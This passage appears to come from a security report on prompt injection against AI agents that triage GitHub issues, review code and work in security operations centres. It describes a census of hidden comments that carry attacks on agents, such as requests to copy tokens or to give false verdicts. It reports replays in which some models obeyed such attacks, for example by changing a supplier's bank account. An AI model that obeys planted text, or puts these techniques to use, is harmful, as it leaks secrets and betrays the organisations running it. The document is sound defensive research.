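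They therefore looked for concealment instead, in the form of HTML comments, which most agents receive but GitHub doesn't display. Software found hidden text in 4.9 million items, most of it harmless, and two language models narrowed these down to 13,141 that seemed to address an agent. In 7,890 of them, all the hidden text came from the project's own template, which GitHub copies into every new issue or pull request. Nakibly and Babo checked the other 5,251 by hand and kept 2,281:

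| Use of the hidden text | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 (67%) | An agent claims an issue so that other agents skip it |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 (16%) | A request for reviews in Japanese |
| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 (15%) | A warning not to edit the part that a person must fill in |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 (2%) | A request to copy the agent's token |

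The models labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but the check by hand confirmed only 32 of those. It also found 11 attacks that the models had given a milder label, for a total of 43. The models' count was therefore more than 20 times too high.

### The 43 attacks

The attacks amount to about one per 3.3 million items, but this rate understates the risk to the projects that attackers choose. Of the 43 attacks, 24 targeted a specific agent the maintainers ran, usually one that triages new issues. Nineteen were in repositories owned by Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. Gemini CLI's repository alone received four between March and August 2026. A well-known project with a triage agent can probably expect a few attempts a year, while a small project without an agent faces little risk.

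In nine attacks, the text named the agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently read the workflow file first. One was in a Gemini CLI issue that looked like a bug report about API keys. A hidden comment told the duplicate-checking agent to store an encoded copy of its GitHub token under a name that resembled its normal output. If a later step had printed that value, the token would have leaked, because GitHub's secret masking would not have hidden the encoded copy.

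Attackers tried to steal secrets in 19 attacks and to obtain a false verdict in eight, for example that an issue had passed a security check. In the other 16, they tried to make the agent do something else for them. One of these involved a small Discord game whose owner has a coding agent implement players' requests for new commands. A player requested a command that would also secretly award that player a million points.

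The total of 43 also overstates the number of attackers. One account posted the same bait in 11 of its own repositories, telling any agent that worked on the issue to first give all of the account's projects a star, GitHub's equivalent of a "like". Six other attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use to prove that an attack works. Bug hunters probably carried out some of these six, although the services can receive real secrets too.

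The census counts attempts and can't show whether any agent obeyed. But the attack text stays available for a long time. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and intact, and only one of the attacked projects had removed the item. Closing an issue doesn't remove its text, so an agent that searches old issues may still read it.

### Replaying the attacks on five models

To estimate whether the attacks could work, Nakibly and Babo gave all 43 items to five models, each acting as the kind of agent the attacker had targeted. The tools were fake and only recorded what the model tried to do. Each model answered once per item with the hidden comments and once without them. With the comments, the results were:

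| Model | Obeyed at least part of the attack | Gave no answer | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 (19%) | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 |

Luna was the smallest and fastest of the five models, so a project might choose it to run on every new issue. It followed the attacker's instructions in eight attacks, seven of which targeted triage agents. It did so in four of the eight attacks meant to produce a false verdict, but in only four of the 19 meant to steal secrets.

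The other models' zero attack success rates are encouraging but don't prove that those models are safe. With 43 items and one answer to each, the test could easily miss an attack success rate of a few percent. The projects' real agents may also use older models or different instructions. When Opus gave no answer, the attack failed but the issue was left unsorted, so an attacker could use hidden text just to stop triage.

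No model followed the attack instructions after the hidden comments were removed, because every attack in the test was in a hidden comment. A simple filter would therefore have stopped these 43 attacks, but it does nothing about instructions in visible text.

### Coordination markers that anyone can forge

Such a filter would also break the systems of many projects whose agents share notes through hidden comments. In the aidevops project, an agent that wants to work on an issue posts a hidden comment claiming it, with the agent's name and the time. It waits eight seconds, rereads the discussion, and starts work only if no other agent claimed the issue first.

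These markers are plain text, so anyone who can comment on the issue can post one in the same format. If the agent or script that reads the marker doesn't check who posted it, a false claim could keep agents away from an issue, and a false approval could help a bad change get through. The census found 47 markers in 10 projects that record an approval, a change ready to merge or a skipped check.

Nakibly and Babo did not examine whether those projects check the author, and they found no attack that copied a project's real markers. The risk is therefore unproven but likely to grow. The number of projects coordinating agents this way rose from 11 to 69 a month in the complete data for June to September.

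### What the census could not see

The census covers only hidden text in public places. It leaves out visible titles and descriptions, private repositories, instruction files, and anything deleted before Nakibly and Babo collected it. It also has limited coverage of comments and of everything before June 2026. In August 2026, GH Archive held only about 2% of the issues in the full collection.

Because of these gaps, the list of 43 misses some of the best-documented attacks. It doesn't include the issue with instructions in its title that probably led to Cline's unauthorised release. A search of GitHub issues also couldn't have found the AGENTS.md planted in a Downloads folder. The list contains none of the prompt injections from hackerbot-claw, the account that tried to take over a Claude reviewer with a poisoned CLAUDE.md.

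### hackerbot-claw's other attacks

That attempt was a small part of a campaign that ran from 21 February to 2 March 2026. The account claimed to run on Claude Opus 4.5, but outsiders can't tell how much a person directed it. Sharma, a co-founder of StepSecurity, lists seven targets:

| Target | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go, a popular list of Go software | Changed a script that the pipeline runs on every pull request | Ran commands and stole a token that could change the project's code |
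| Akri | Changed a script that any user could start with a comment | Ran commands |
| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | Put a command in a branch name | Probably ran commands |
| Datadog's datadog-iac-scanner | Put a command in a file name | Probably ran commands |
| ambient-code/platform | Replaced CLAUDE.md | The agent refused |
| Trivy, a vulnerability scanner | Changed a set-up step in the pipeline | Stole a credential and took over the repository |
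| RustPython | Put a command in a branch name | Part of the command ran, then failed |

Sharma's article gives the number of successes as four, five and six in different places. The list shows five, or six if the partial success at RustPython is counted. Other reports also differ on the dates. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) dates the end of the campaign to 28 February, before the attack on RustPython.

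In each successful attack, the pipeline either ran a stranger's code with the project's own permissions or inserted a stranger's text into a shell command. None of the attacks required a language model to follow planted instructions. Both mistakes are older than AI agents, and projects that don't use agents can still make them.

Trivy suffered the most damage. Someone used the stolen credential to change the repository directly nineteen minutes after Trivy's pipeline ran the attacker's code. According to Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, the attacker also made the repository private, deleted years of releases and published a suspicious file for Trivy's editor extension.

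### Datadog's account

*When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, describes the attack from inside Datadog, which makes monitoring software, and confirms that the file-name attack ran a command. An AI reviewer flagged the first malicious pull request 33 seconds after it opened, but the pipeline had run the attacker's command 16 seconds earlier. That command failed. A second attempt 18 minutes later worked, and the attacker used it to add a harmless change on a separate branch.

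The damage stopped there because Datadog had already limited what the job could do. The job's token could write to the repository, but company-wide rules prevented it from changing the main branch or release tags, and the job had no critical secrets. Datadog merged a fix about 11 hours after the first pull request.

Hamsen and colleagues report a second set of prompt injections, which Sharma's list doesn't include. About two hours after the first pull request, hackerbot-claw opened two issues in another Datadog repository, where a Claude-based agent assigns new issues to teams. One contained an instruction to label every open issue, and the other an instruction to add the attacker to the file that lists who reviews changes. The attacker had evidently studied the agent's instructions, because one issue included text telling the agent to ignore a specific warning in them. Claude recognised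 both attempts and carried on with its normal task.

Including the two attempts against ambient-code, this account made four known prompt injection attempts, all of which failed. Four attempts are too few to show that such agents are safe. Hamsen and colleagues cite an estimate from the Claude Opus 4.6 system card that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of succeeding at least once. At that rate, four attempts would usually all fail.

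### No confirmed case in a working SOC

As of early December 2026, no public report appears to confirm that a real attacker has used prompt injection through logs against a working SOC. In the reported attacks of this kind, blocked requests left instructions in security logs. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* describes all of them as controlled laboratory tests. A 2026 talk at the Black Hat security conference noted that attackers had targeted AI-based analysis, but raised the question of whether the threat to SOCs was realistic.

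The closest real case is a Mac backdoor, described in SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight*, that was uploaded to a public malware database in May 2026. It contains 38 fake system messages for an AI agent to read. The messages report expired credentials, a full disk and repeated failures, and imitate the formatting that a triage tool might put around its data. They are apparently meant to make the agent give up on the analysis. SentinelLABS links the backdoor to North Korea with high confidence, but doesn't report that the messages worked against any triage system.

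Two other reports suggest that attackers are interested in prompt injection. TechNadu's *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* describes a phishing email with hidden text that may have been aimed at AI triage, though the researcher who found it wasn't certain of the intent. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes criminals selling tools that hide instructions in emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, with prices starting at about $150 a month. It also says that most reporting on prompt injection still comes from research, and suggests that criminals have little reason to change methods while deceiving people works so well.

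Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* comes closer to recording successful injections. Wiz ran honeypots, decoy systems that record what attackers do, and saw commands that it attributes to prompt injection. The commands contacted an outside server to confirm that they had run, and some sessions ended with the installation of cryptocurrency-mining software. But Wiz inferred the prompts from the commands rather than capturing them. The decoys were also general AI tools exposed to the internet, not SOC agents.

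The lack of a confirmed SOC case is weak evidence that attackers aren't trying, because a successful attack would be very hard to notice. If planted text makes an agent dismiss an alert, the closed alert looks like thousands of others. LevelBlue showed that planted text can also falsify the agent's summary, so reading the summary may not reveal the attack.

If the SOC later discovers the intrusion and finds the planted text in its logs, investigators would still have to show that the text caused the dismissal, because models often dismiss real attacks without any manipulation, as flash-lite did in Canale's simulation. They would need a record of exactly what the agent read, and ideally they would rerun the case without the planted text. Even then, the company might not publish its findings.

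Outsiders can't search private logs the way Nakibly and Babo searched GitHub, but a SOC can search its own. Keyword searches might work better there than on GitHub, since few legitimate usernames or browser names contain instructions to an AI agent, but they would still miss injected text that gives a plausible cover story.

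## Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

Filters and warnings in the prompt make injections less likely to work, but don't stop them all. In Pandey and Bhujang's log tests, the best defence still let through more than a fifth of attacks of the two kinds that worked well. Removing hidden comments doesn't stop injections in visible text.

Programmers can remove the flaw behind SQL injection, but David C warns that filters don't remove the flaw behind prompt injection, and an attacker can reword a blocked phrase in endless ways. He prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who has fewer. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, the task may not suit a language model.

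Newer models resist prompt injection well, but an attacker can keep trying. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which attacks that impersonated an authority or the user succeeded in 3.4% of about 111,000 attempts. If every attempt were that likely to succeed, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success in about 20 attempts, which anyone could make by opening 20 issues on GitHub.

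Defenders should assume that some injections will succeed and limit the harm they can do. David C passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent that reads a stranger's issue could then do only what the stranger could already do. Ordinary software has to enforce this rule, because a hijacked model may ignore limits set only in its instructions.

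A SOC agent can't follow the rule strictly, because it reads text from anonymous attackers, who have no right to see any of the logs it has to search.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is less strict. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

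An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision. The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta but also counts changes the agent makes, so it covers an agent that dismisses a true alert without sending any data out.

A triage agent that reads logs, searches confidential records and closes alerts has all three properties. The SOC can't keep untrusted text out of the logs, so in practice it has to either stop the agent from closing alerts or have a person check each closure. A coding agent has more options. In one of Meta's examples, an internal agent can still access and change production systems, but it reads only text from approved authors.

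Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't prevent lesser harms, such as false information in the agent's answer. This gap is serious in a SOC, where a false summary can send an analyst to the wrong machine.

The rule also fails when agents work in teams. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, built a team of five agents to pay a company's suppliers. One agent read the suppliers' emails but could do nothing else, while others could see private records and make changes but never read email. Each agent obeyed the Rule of Two, but they passed text to each other directly and through a shared ledger, so an instruction in an email could reach an agent with the power to act on it.

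Alhindi sent the team a genuine invoice with a note asking any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. The note reached the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs, and the coordinator changed the account in seven of those. Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a small parser with no model, which extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. In another 40 runs, the note never reached an agent.

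To apply the Rule of Two properly, a SOC has to trace where text can travel across the whole team, including through shared case records and stored notes.

### Giving an agent only the tools for its task

Alhindi also measured the effect of least privilege alone. The test ran 249 attack cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the data an agent reads, against an agent using OpenAI's small model gpt-4o-mini. The attack success rate fell from 48% when the agent could use every tool to 7% when the operating system's kernel blocked every tool the task didn't need.

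With no attack present, the agent completed 58% of its tasks under these limits and 68% without them. Alhindi found no statistically significant loss, but with only 37 such tasks, the test could easily miss a real drop of ten points. The permissions also came from the benchmark's own solutions, so each agent had exactly the tools it needed. An owner who has to set permissions before knowing the task would probably allow more.

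All the attacks that still succeeded used tools that the task required. About half sent money to the attacker through the payment tool, which the agent needed to pay a bill. A containment agent has the same weakness, because an attacker can try to make it suspend the wrong account. A narrower tool would help, such as one that can suspend only accounts named in the alert.

Refused calls can also be a sign of an attack. The kernel blocked 2,095 calls from the fooled model, and David C recommends watching for failed calls because attackers usually need several attempts to refine an attack. Some alerts will be false alarms, since models also try to use unnecessary tools during legitimate tasks.

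### CaMeL: one model plans, another reads

A stronger design keeps untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. Willison proposed this split in 2023, and researchers at Google and ETH Zurich developed it into CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in 2025. It works as follows:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, then writes a short program containing every step.
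2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the results of each search in variables that the planning model never sees.
3. If a step requires someone to understand outside text, the interpreter gives the text to a second model that has no tools, and stores its answer in another variable.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from, including values calculated from other values. Before each tool call, it checks these records against the owner's policies, which might forbid sending private data to an outside address.

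Suppose a SOC asks such an agent to find a machine's owner and open a case, and a log entry contains an instruction to email the case notes to an attacker. The planning model never reads the entry, and its program has no step that sends email. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an injection reaching the second model can change only the value of a variable. It might put the wrong owner in the case, but it can't add an action.

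Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL with five models, using 949 attacks on each. They divided every task among several agents and left the data policies off, so the test covered only the separation of planning from reading. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. The remaining attacks all succeeded when one agent put outside text into its request to another, whose planning model then read the text as a trusted instruction. When the researchers sent outside data through a separate channel, no attacks succeeded.

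On a separate benchmark of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the share that agents completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate channel lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. One difficulty is that the planning model has to write code for search results it hasn't seen, so it needs an exact description of their format. SOC logs come in many formats, which would make this harder.

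None of the 949 attacks worked on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so the test showed a drawback to adding CaMeL but no benefit. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the model is immune, because attackers who adapt to a model do better than a fixed set of attacks.

Other tests suggest that the policies matter too. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against CaMeL with its policies off. With them on, every attack failed, but the paper describes the effect on ordinary work as a "utility collapse". It also found that the separation can fail when the user asks the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop that carried out whatever the file said. A developer who tells an agent to do what an issue asks takes a similar risk.

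### Where tracking the data falls short

CaMeL limits an agent's actions more than its judgements. Outside data can still determine which branch of a plan the interpreter follows. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a failure. In triage, branch steering may be all an attacker needs. A plan to close the alert if it is harmless and otherwise escalate it already includes the step the attacker wants, closing the alert, and a believable cover story in the log could trigger that step.

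Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, point out that a malicious rule saved in an agent's memory may return in a later session as trusted guidance, even though it came from a stranger. An agent's memory therefore needs its own controls on what the agent may save and reuse. Automatically trusting messages from inside the organisation is also a problem, because an attacker may be an insider or use a stolen account.

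In software development, legitimate instructions and values often come from strangers. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) tested a system that checks where the values in an agent's actions came from. The system scored 97.0% to 99.4% for usefulness with agents doing work such as banking or travel booking, but 91.8% to 93.7% with agents working on GitHub or shopping sites. A GitHub agent often needs a file name or version number from an issue, and the checks can't always distinguish it from a value an attacker planted.

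*Twin Agent* (2026) proposes a looser separation for such work. One agent reads the bug report and sends limited hints to a second agent, which has the privileges and makes the changes. The second agent can adapt its plan as it learns more, which suits debugging better than a program written in advance. But the hints still derive from a stranger's text, so a false hint could mislead the second agent.

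### Controls for a build pipeline

Most pipeline owners can't redesign their agent, but they can change what it finds on the runner. Isbarov and colleagues tested several countermeasures against nine of GitInject's attacks, all of which arrived through pull requests. They also ran five ordinary review tasks to see what each countermeasure broke:

| Countermeasure | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 5) | What still worked |
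|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 | Everything |
| Checkout saves no token | 6 | 5 | Corrupted reviews, theft of the Gemini key, running up the bill |
| Agent has restricted tools | 5 | 4 | Corrupted reviews, running up the bill |
| Workflow removes Markdown files | 3 | 4 | Both attacks through descriptions, running up the bill |
| Agent can advise but not merge | 9 | 4 | Everything |
| Only trusted authors trigger the agent | 0 | 4 | None of the nine |
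| No saved token, restricted tools and no Markdown | 2 | 4 | One corrupted review, running up the bill |
| The same three, plus trusted authors only | 0 | 3 | None of the nine |

Every project should stop checkout from saving its token, even if it has no agent. This change takes one line in the workflow file and broke none of the five ordinary tasks tested. For projects that want automatic reviews of outside contributions, Isbarov and colleagues recommend also restricting the agent's tools and removing Markdown files. Limiting the agent to trusted authors stopped all nine attacks, but it also prevented the agent from reviewing outsiders' contributions, which was its purpose. Because the tests covered only five ordinary tasks, they give only a rough estimate of how much these defences disrupt normal work.

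Removing Markdown files also prevents the agent from reviewing changes to the documentation. A better approach is to load instruction files only from the approved branch and treat the contributor's version as text to review. GitInject's test did not include this option. The main drawback of this approach is that new guidance takes effect only after a maintainer merges it. The owner also has to know every kind of file the agent can take instructions from, and vendors keep adding more. For example, Gemini CLI can load commands from TOML files, and Claude's component supports tools written in Python or TypeScript.

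A read-only token limits what a thief can do with it, but a hijacked agent can still write a false review. If the agent has to label issues or post comments, the owner can split the work into two jobs. The first runs the agent with a read-only token and produces a result in a fixed form, such as one label from a list. The second, which contains no model, checks the result and applies it with a token that can write. The agent can then do only what the fixed form allows, so this arrangement suits sorting issues better than writing patches.

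Jobs that run an agent should not share a cache with the release job. In Cline's pipeline, the triage job shared its cache with the release job. Separate caches make release builds slower, because the builds have to download their packages again.

Restricting outbound traffic blocks the simplest ways of sending data to an attacker's server, although someone has to maintain the list of permitted addresses. It can't block every route. Guan's attack on Copilot, for example, went through GitHub itself.

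### Controls for a SOC

A SOC can start by recording where each piece of log data came from. The address that a server records for a connection is much more reliable than the browser name. In LevelBlue's demonstrations, planted text replaced the recorded address, which can't happen if software copies that address straight into the case. Someone has to classify the fields for every log source and update the list when a format changes.

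Raw log text should also stay separate from the agent's instructions. For many alerts, a parser like Alhindi's can supply the address, time, number of attempts and server's response without showing the attacker's words to any model. When the attacker's words are the evidence, a model without tools can describe them for the agent or an analyst. A parser will miss clues that its programmer didn't expect, and the model's description can be wrong.

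The SOC can let the agent read data only from the machines and accounts in the current case, and extend its access when the investigation requires more. This would have kept the agent in Patel's account away from payroll data. The Frontier Model Forum calls this adaptive least privilege and lists it as an open research question, partly because it makes recurring tasks less convenient. It could also slow a SOC's pursuit of an intruder who moves quickly between machines.

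An agent's outbound access also needs limits. The Frontier Model Forum describes systems that stop agents from automatically opening web addresses that aren't already publicly indexed, because an attacker can use a custom address to carry stolen data. But phishing links are often new and not indexed, so a SOC that needs to open them should use an isolated machine with no case data on it.

Finally, a program should check the evidence before the agent can dismiss an alert. To catch a false claim of an authorised repair, like the one in Canale's test, the program would look for a matching change request in a system the attacker can't edit, and block the dismissal if there was none. It should not accept the agent's statement that such a request exists.

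Across the five common designs in ALERT-BENCH, a program that blocked every dismissal for which the agent's searches had found no records would have caught 211 missed attacks and sent 937 harmless alerts to analysts. At the same rates, a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, ten of them real attacks, would catch about two more attacks but escalate about 1,830 more harmless alerts. At ten minutes each, these would fill 38 eight-hour shifts. An agent that searched better would leave fewer such cases, and a list of the company's own scanners might clear others automatically. Without such improvements, few SOCs would have enough analysts to apply the rule to every alert, so they might apply it first to their most important machines.

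### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

Many of these limits depend on identifying which agent is making a request. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper published in February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project on this at NIST, the US standards agency. Its possible test cases include security agents and agents in software deployment. The paper describes security agents as a higher risk because of the sensitive data they read.

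The project would explore ways for access systems to distinguish agents from people and link each agent to the user it acts for. Logs would record the agent's actions under its own identity. If an agent uses an analyst's account, investigators can't easily tell which of them closed an alert, and disabling the account locks out both.

The paper leaves open whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task, and how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need. It lists standards that can support short-lived credentials, although it doesn't prescribe such credentials. SPIFFE, for example, gives running programs a cryptographic identity, and OAuth issues tokens with defined permissions. When a pipeline job starts, an identity service could check which workflow is running and issue a token that works only for that job and expires minutes later.

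Such a token might have prevented Cline's unauthorised release, which came a week after an anonymous person claimed to hold working credentials. It might not have protected Trivy, where someone used the stolen credential within 19 minutes, so short-lived tokens still need narrow permissions. They also make the pipeline depend on the identity service, and a failure there can stop a release.

An agent with its own identity can still misuse its permissions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised.

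NIST's work on agent identity is at an early stage. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST has received more than 600 formal responses to its concept paper and plans a demonstration project. NIST (2026) has finalised general guidelines on protecting access tokens, which organisations can use now.

### Which control breaks which link

An attacker usually needs several steps to succeed, so a defender can choose where to break the chain:

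| Link in the attack | Control that breaks it | What the control costs |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's text starts the agent | Let only trusted authors trigger it | Outsiders get no automatic service |
| The agent obeys the stranger's instruction file | Load instruction files only from the approved branch | New guidance waits for a merge, and the owner has to track every file type the agent obeys |
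| Planted text reaches the model that acts | Use a parser, or a separate model without tools, to read it | A parser misses unexpected clues; CaMeL cut task completion by 13 to 22 percentage points |
| The hijacked agent uses a tool its task doesn't need | Set permissions for each task | Task completion fell from 68% to 58% in Alhindi's test |
| The agent finds a credential | Leave no token on the runner and issue short-lived ones | No measured loss from the checkout setting; short-lived tokens need an identity service |
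| The agent sends data out | Restrict outbound traffic | Someone has to maintain the list, and permitted services remain a way out |
| The agent's job changes the code or labels | Give it a read-only token and let a separate job write | The agent can make only changes that fit a fixed form |
| The agent's job tampers with a later release | Keep separate caches | Release builds take longer |
| Planted text returns from memory or a case record | Keep its origin attached and restrict what the agent can save | The agent can reuse less of what it learned |
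| The agent dismisses a real alert | Have a program check the evidence first | Up to about 1,830 extra false escalations per 10,000 alerts, at ALERT-BENCH rates |
| The agent approves a flawed change | Have a maintainer read the change | The maintainer's time |

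## Testing an agent before relying on it

Limits on an agent's access reduce the harm it can do but don't show whether its verdicts are right. A vendor's figures don't settle this either, because they come from other networks and other attacks. An organisation has to test the agent on its own systems, and it makes sense to start with the tests that can do the least damage:

| Stage | What the testers do | What it can show | What it can't show |
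|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Give the agent past incidents and hide the outcomes | Whether it recognises attacks the organisation has already seen | How it handles new attacks, or old ones that nobody caught |
| Shadow running | Let it decide on live cases without acting on its decisions | How much work it would create, and where it disagrees with staff | Attacks that both the agent and the staff miss |
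| Planted attacks | Stage harmless attacks on the real systems | Whether the whole chain works, from log entry to verdict | How it handles attacks the testers didn't think of |
| Adaptive red-teaming | Have people attack the agent and change their approach when they fail | That a weakness exists | That no weakness exists |
| Retesting | Repeat the earlier stages after a change of model, prompt or tool | Whether the change broke something the tests cover | Whether it broke anything else |

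### Replaying past incidents

In a replay, the agent receives each alert as it first appeared, and the testers compare its verdict with what staff eventually found. Hiding the answer is the hard part, because case notes, later tickets and detection rules written after the incident all reveal it. The testers therefore have to restore the records to their state at the time of the alert. A threat-intelligence service can also reveal the answer if it now lists an address that nobody had reported at that time. Famous incidents are a poor choice because they may be in the model's training data, as Splunk's public exercise apparently was for Claude Opus 4.8. The set also needs plenty of harmless alerts, or an agent that escalates everything will score highly.

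Some tests save time by replaying a recorded session up to a chosen point, then letting a different model take over. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's report on its own model, describes such a test with 85 recorded sessions from coding agents and personal assistants. It warns that a model can behave unexpectedly when it continues from another model's steps. Having the tested model start from the original alert avoids this problem.

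Written reports are harder to mark than verdicts. Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, drew up a checklist for SOC reports from 13 public guidelines and interviews with 15 practitioners. It covers, for example, whether the conclusion is clear, whether the next actions are concrete and prioritised, and whether the report states its assumptions. They then had a language model mark reports against the checklist, and found that its ratings matched veteran practitioners' views better than existing automatic methods did.

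A model that grades the agent's reports has the same weakness as the agent, because it will read any attacker's text that a report quotes. Ordinary software should therefore check whatever it can, such as whether the address in the report matches the one in the log.

### Elastic's record of tool calls

In August 2026, Elastic published a method for comparing models in a SOC agent that records what each model did as well as what it answered, because a correct answer can still be a guess. The tests run on a platform that Elastic sells, and the tasks follow that platform's features, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would perform in a rival product.

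Elastic's software first fills a live system with the traces of one invented intrusion, in which a harmless-looking Windows program loads a malicious file. Every model then works with the same agent, tools and data, and receives the same 21 requests, which cover seven kinds of work at three levels of difficulty. An easy request names the task, while a hard one may be vague or slightly misleading, such as a question about whether "noise" from the infected machine is a false positive. The tools are real, so a model can open an actual case or create an actual Slack channel for the incident. The software archives the channel afterwards.

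The malicious file has the hash of EICAR, a harmless test file that antivirus programs flag by design. The right answer therefore stays the same on every run, and nobody has to handle real malware.

For each request, the software saves the answer, the time taken, and every tool call with its parameters and result. If a model declares a file malicious without looking it up, the record shows that it made no search, and Elastic scores the answer at most 6 out of 10, even if it is right. Labels such as "Model A" hide each model's identity from the judges. When a model writes an automated workflow, the software runs it to see whether it works.

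A SOC that copies the method should be stricter about invented verdicts and about timeouts and errors. Six out of ten is a generous score for an invented verdict, and a few such verdicts would barely lower the average. Elastic also leaves timeouts and errors out of the quality score and reports them separately. That is fair when comparing models, but in a working SOC, an alert is missed if the agent times out on it and no one else picks it up.

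The main limitation is that all 21 requests concern one genuine intrusion. An agent that suspected everything would rarely be wrong, and a miss rate can't be estimated from a single incident. Elastic's most useful finding is that models rank differently on different kinds of work, so a model that is good at threat hunting may still be a mediocre choice for a response that takes several steps in order.

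A second Elastic test asks models to sort about 95 alerts into eight separate intrusions. Elastic also warns that alerts left over from the first test would make the answer key wrong without producing an error message. The software therefore prints the alert counts and waits for a person to confirm them before the test starts.

### How many attacks a test needs

Suppose an agent misses a share *p* of all attacks. If a test contains *n* independent attacks, the chance that the agent catches them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If it does catch them all, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Unless *n* is very small, that value is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

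An agent that catches all 30 attacks in a replay could therefore still be missing one in ten. To show a miss rate below 1%, it has to catch about 300 in a row. Every miss makes the test longer:

| Miss rate to rule out | Attacks needed with no misses | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,740 | about 6,290 |

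Testers have to set the number of attacks before the test begins. If they keep adding attacks until the result looks good, that result may be due to chance.

The same arithmetic applies to tests of prompt injection. Four of the five models that Nakibly and Babo tested obeyed none of the 43 attacks found on GitHub, but the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be as high as about 7%.

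AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5% to 6.3% for its miss rate if the alerts were independent. The real interval is wider because 220 of the alerts came from two kinds of web scanning, and an agent that misjudges one alert from a scan will probably misjudge the next.

Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of alerts in each campaign and *r* is the correlation between verdicts within a campaign. If, for example, the 225 alerts came from five campaigns of 45 and *r* were only 0.1, they would count as about 42 independent alerts, and the interval would run from roughly 0.7% to 13%.

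A SOC should therefore count intrusions as well as alerts. Few organisations have 300 separate intrusions on file, so most can't show a miss rate below 1% from their own history. A vendor that claims such a rate should be able to say how many separate attacks it tested. False escalations are much easier to measure because harmless alerts are common. With 9,990 harmless alerts, a SOC could estimate a false-escalation rate of 1.2% to within about 0.2 percentage points, although repeated alerts from the same harmless cause would widen that margin too.

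### Shadow running

Shadow running tests the agent on live alerts, which include the odd log formats and half-finished projects that a replay set tends to leave out. Analysts decide every case as usual, and the agent's verdict goes into a separate record. The analysts shouldn't see that verdict before they decide, or they may start to copy it.

Comparing an agent's verdicts with those of analysts measures agreement rather than accuracy. Begimher and colleagues estimate that experienced analysts catch 85% to 90% of attacks. An agent that agreed with them on every alert would miss the other 10% to 15%, but the comparison would show no misses. If the agent caught an attack that the analysts had dismissed, the comparison would count it as a false alarm.

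Disagreements should therefore go to a third person who doesn't know which verdict came from the agent. This won't catch attacks that both sides dismissed, and random spot checks will rarely find them.

A SOC with ten real alerts a day would need a month of shadow running to collect 300, and those alerts might come from only a handful of intrusions. Shadow running also does not show what happens after the agent acts, such as which automated jobs fail when it disables an account.

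A shadow agent can do harm even though nobody follows its verdicts, because it reads attackers' text and holds credentials, so it needs the same limits on access and outbound traffic as a live one.

### Planted attacks and misleading simulators

Testers know the right answer for a planted attack because they created it. Staff can run a harmless version of an attack on the live network and put instructions to the agent in a username or browser name. This tests parts of the chain that a replay may skip, including whether the SIEM shortens the planted text before the agent reads it.

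Testers should run each test with and without the planted text. Otherwise they may blame prompt injection for mistakes the model would have made anyway, which were common with flash-lite in Canale's simulation.

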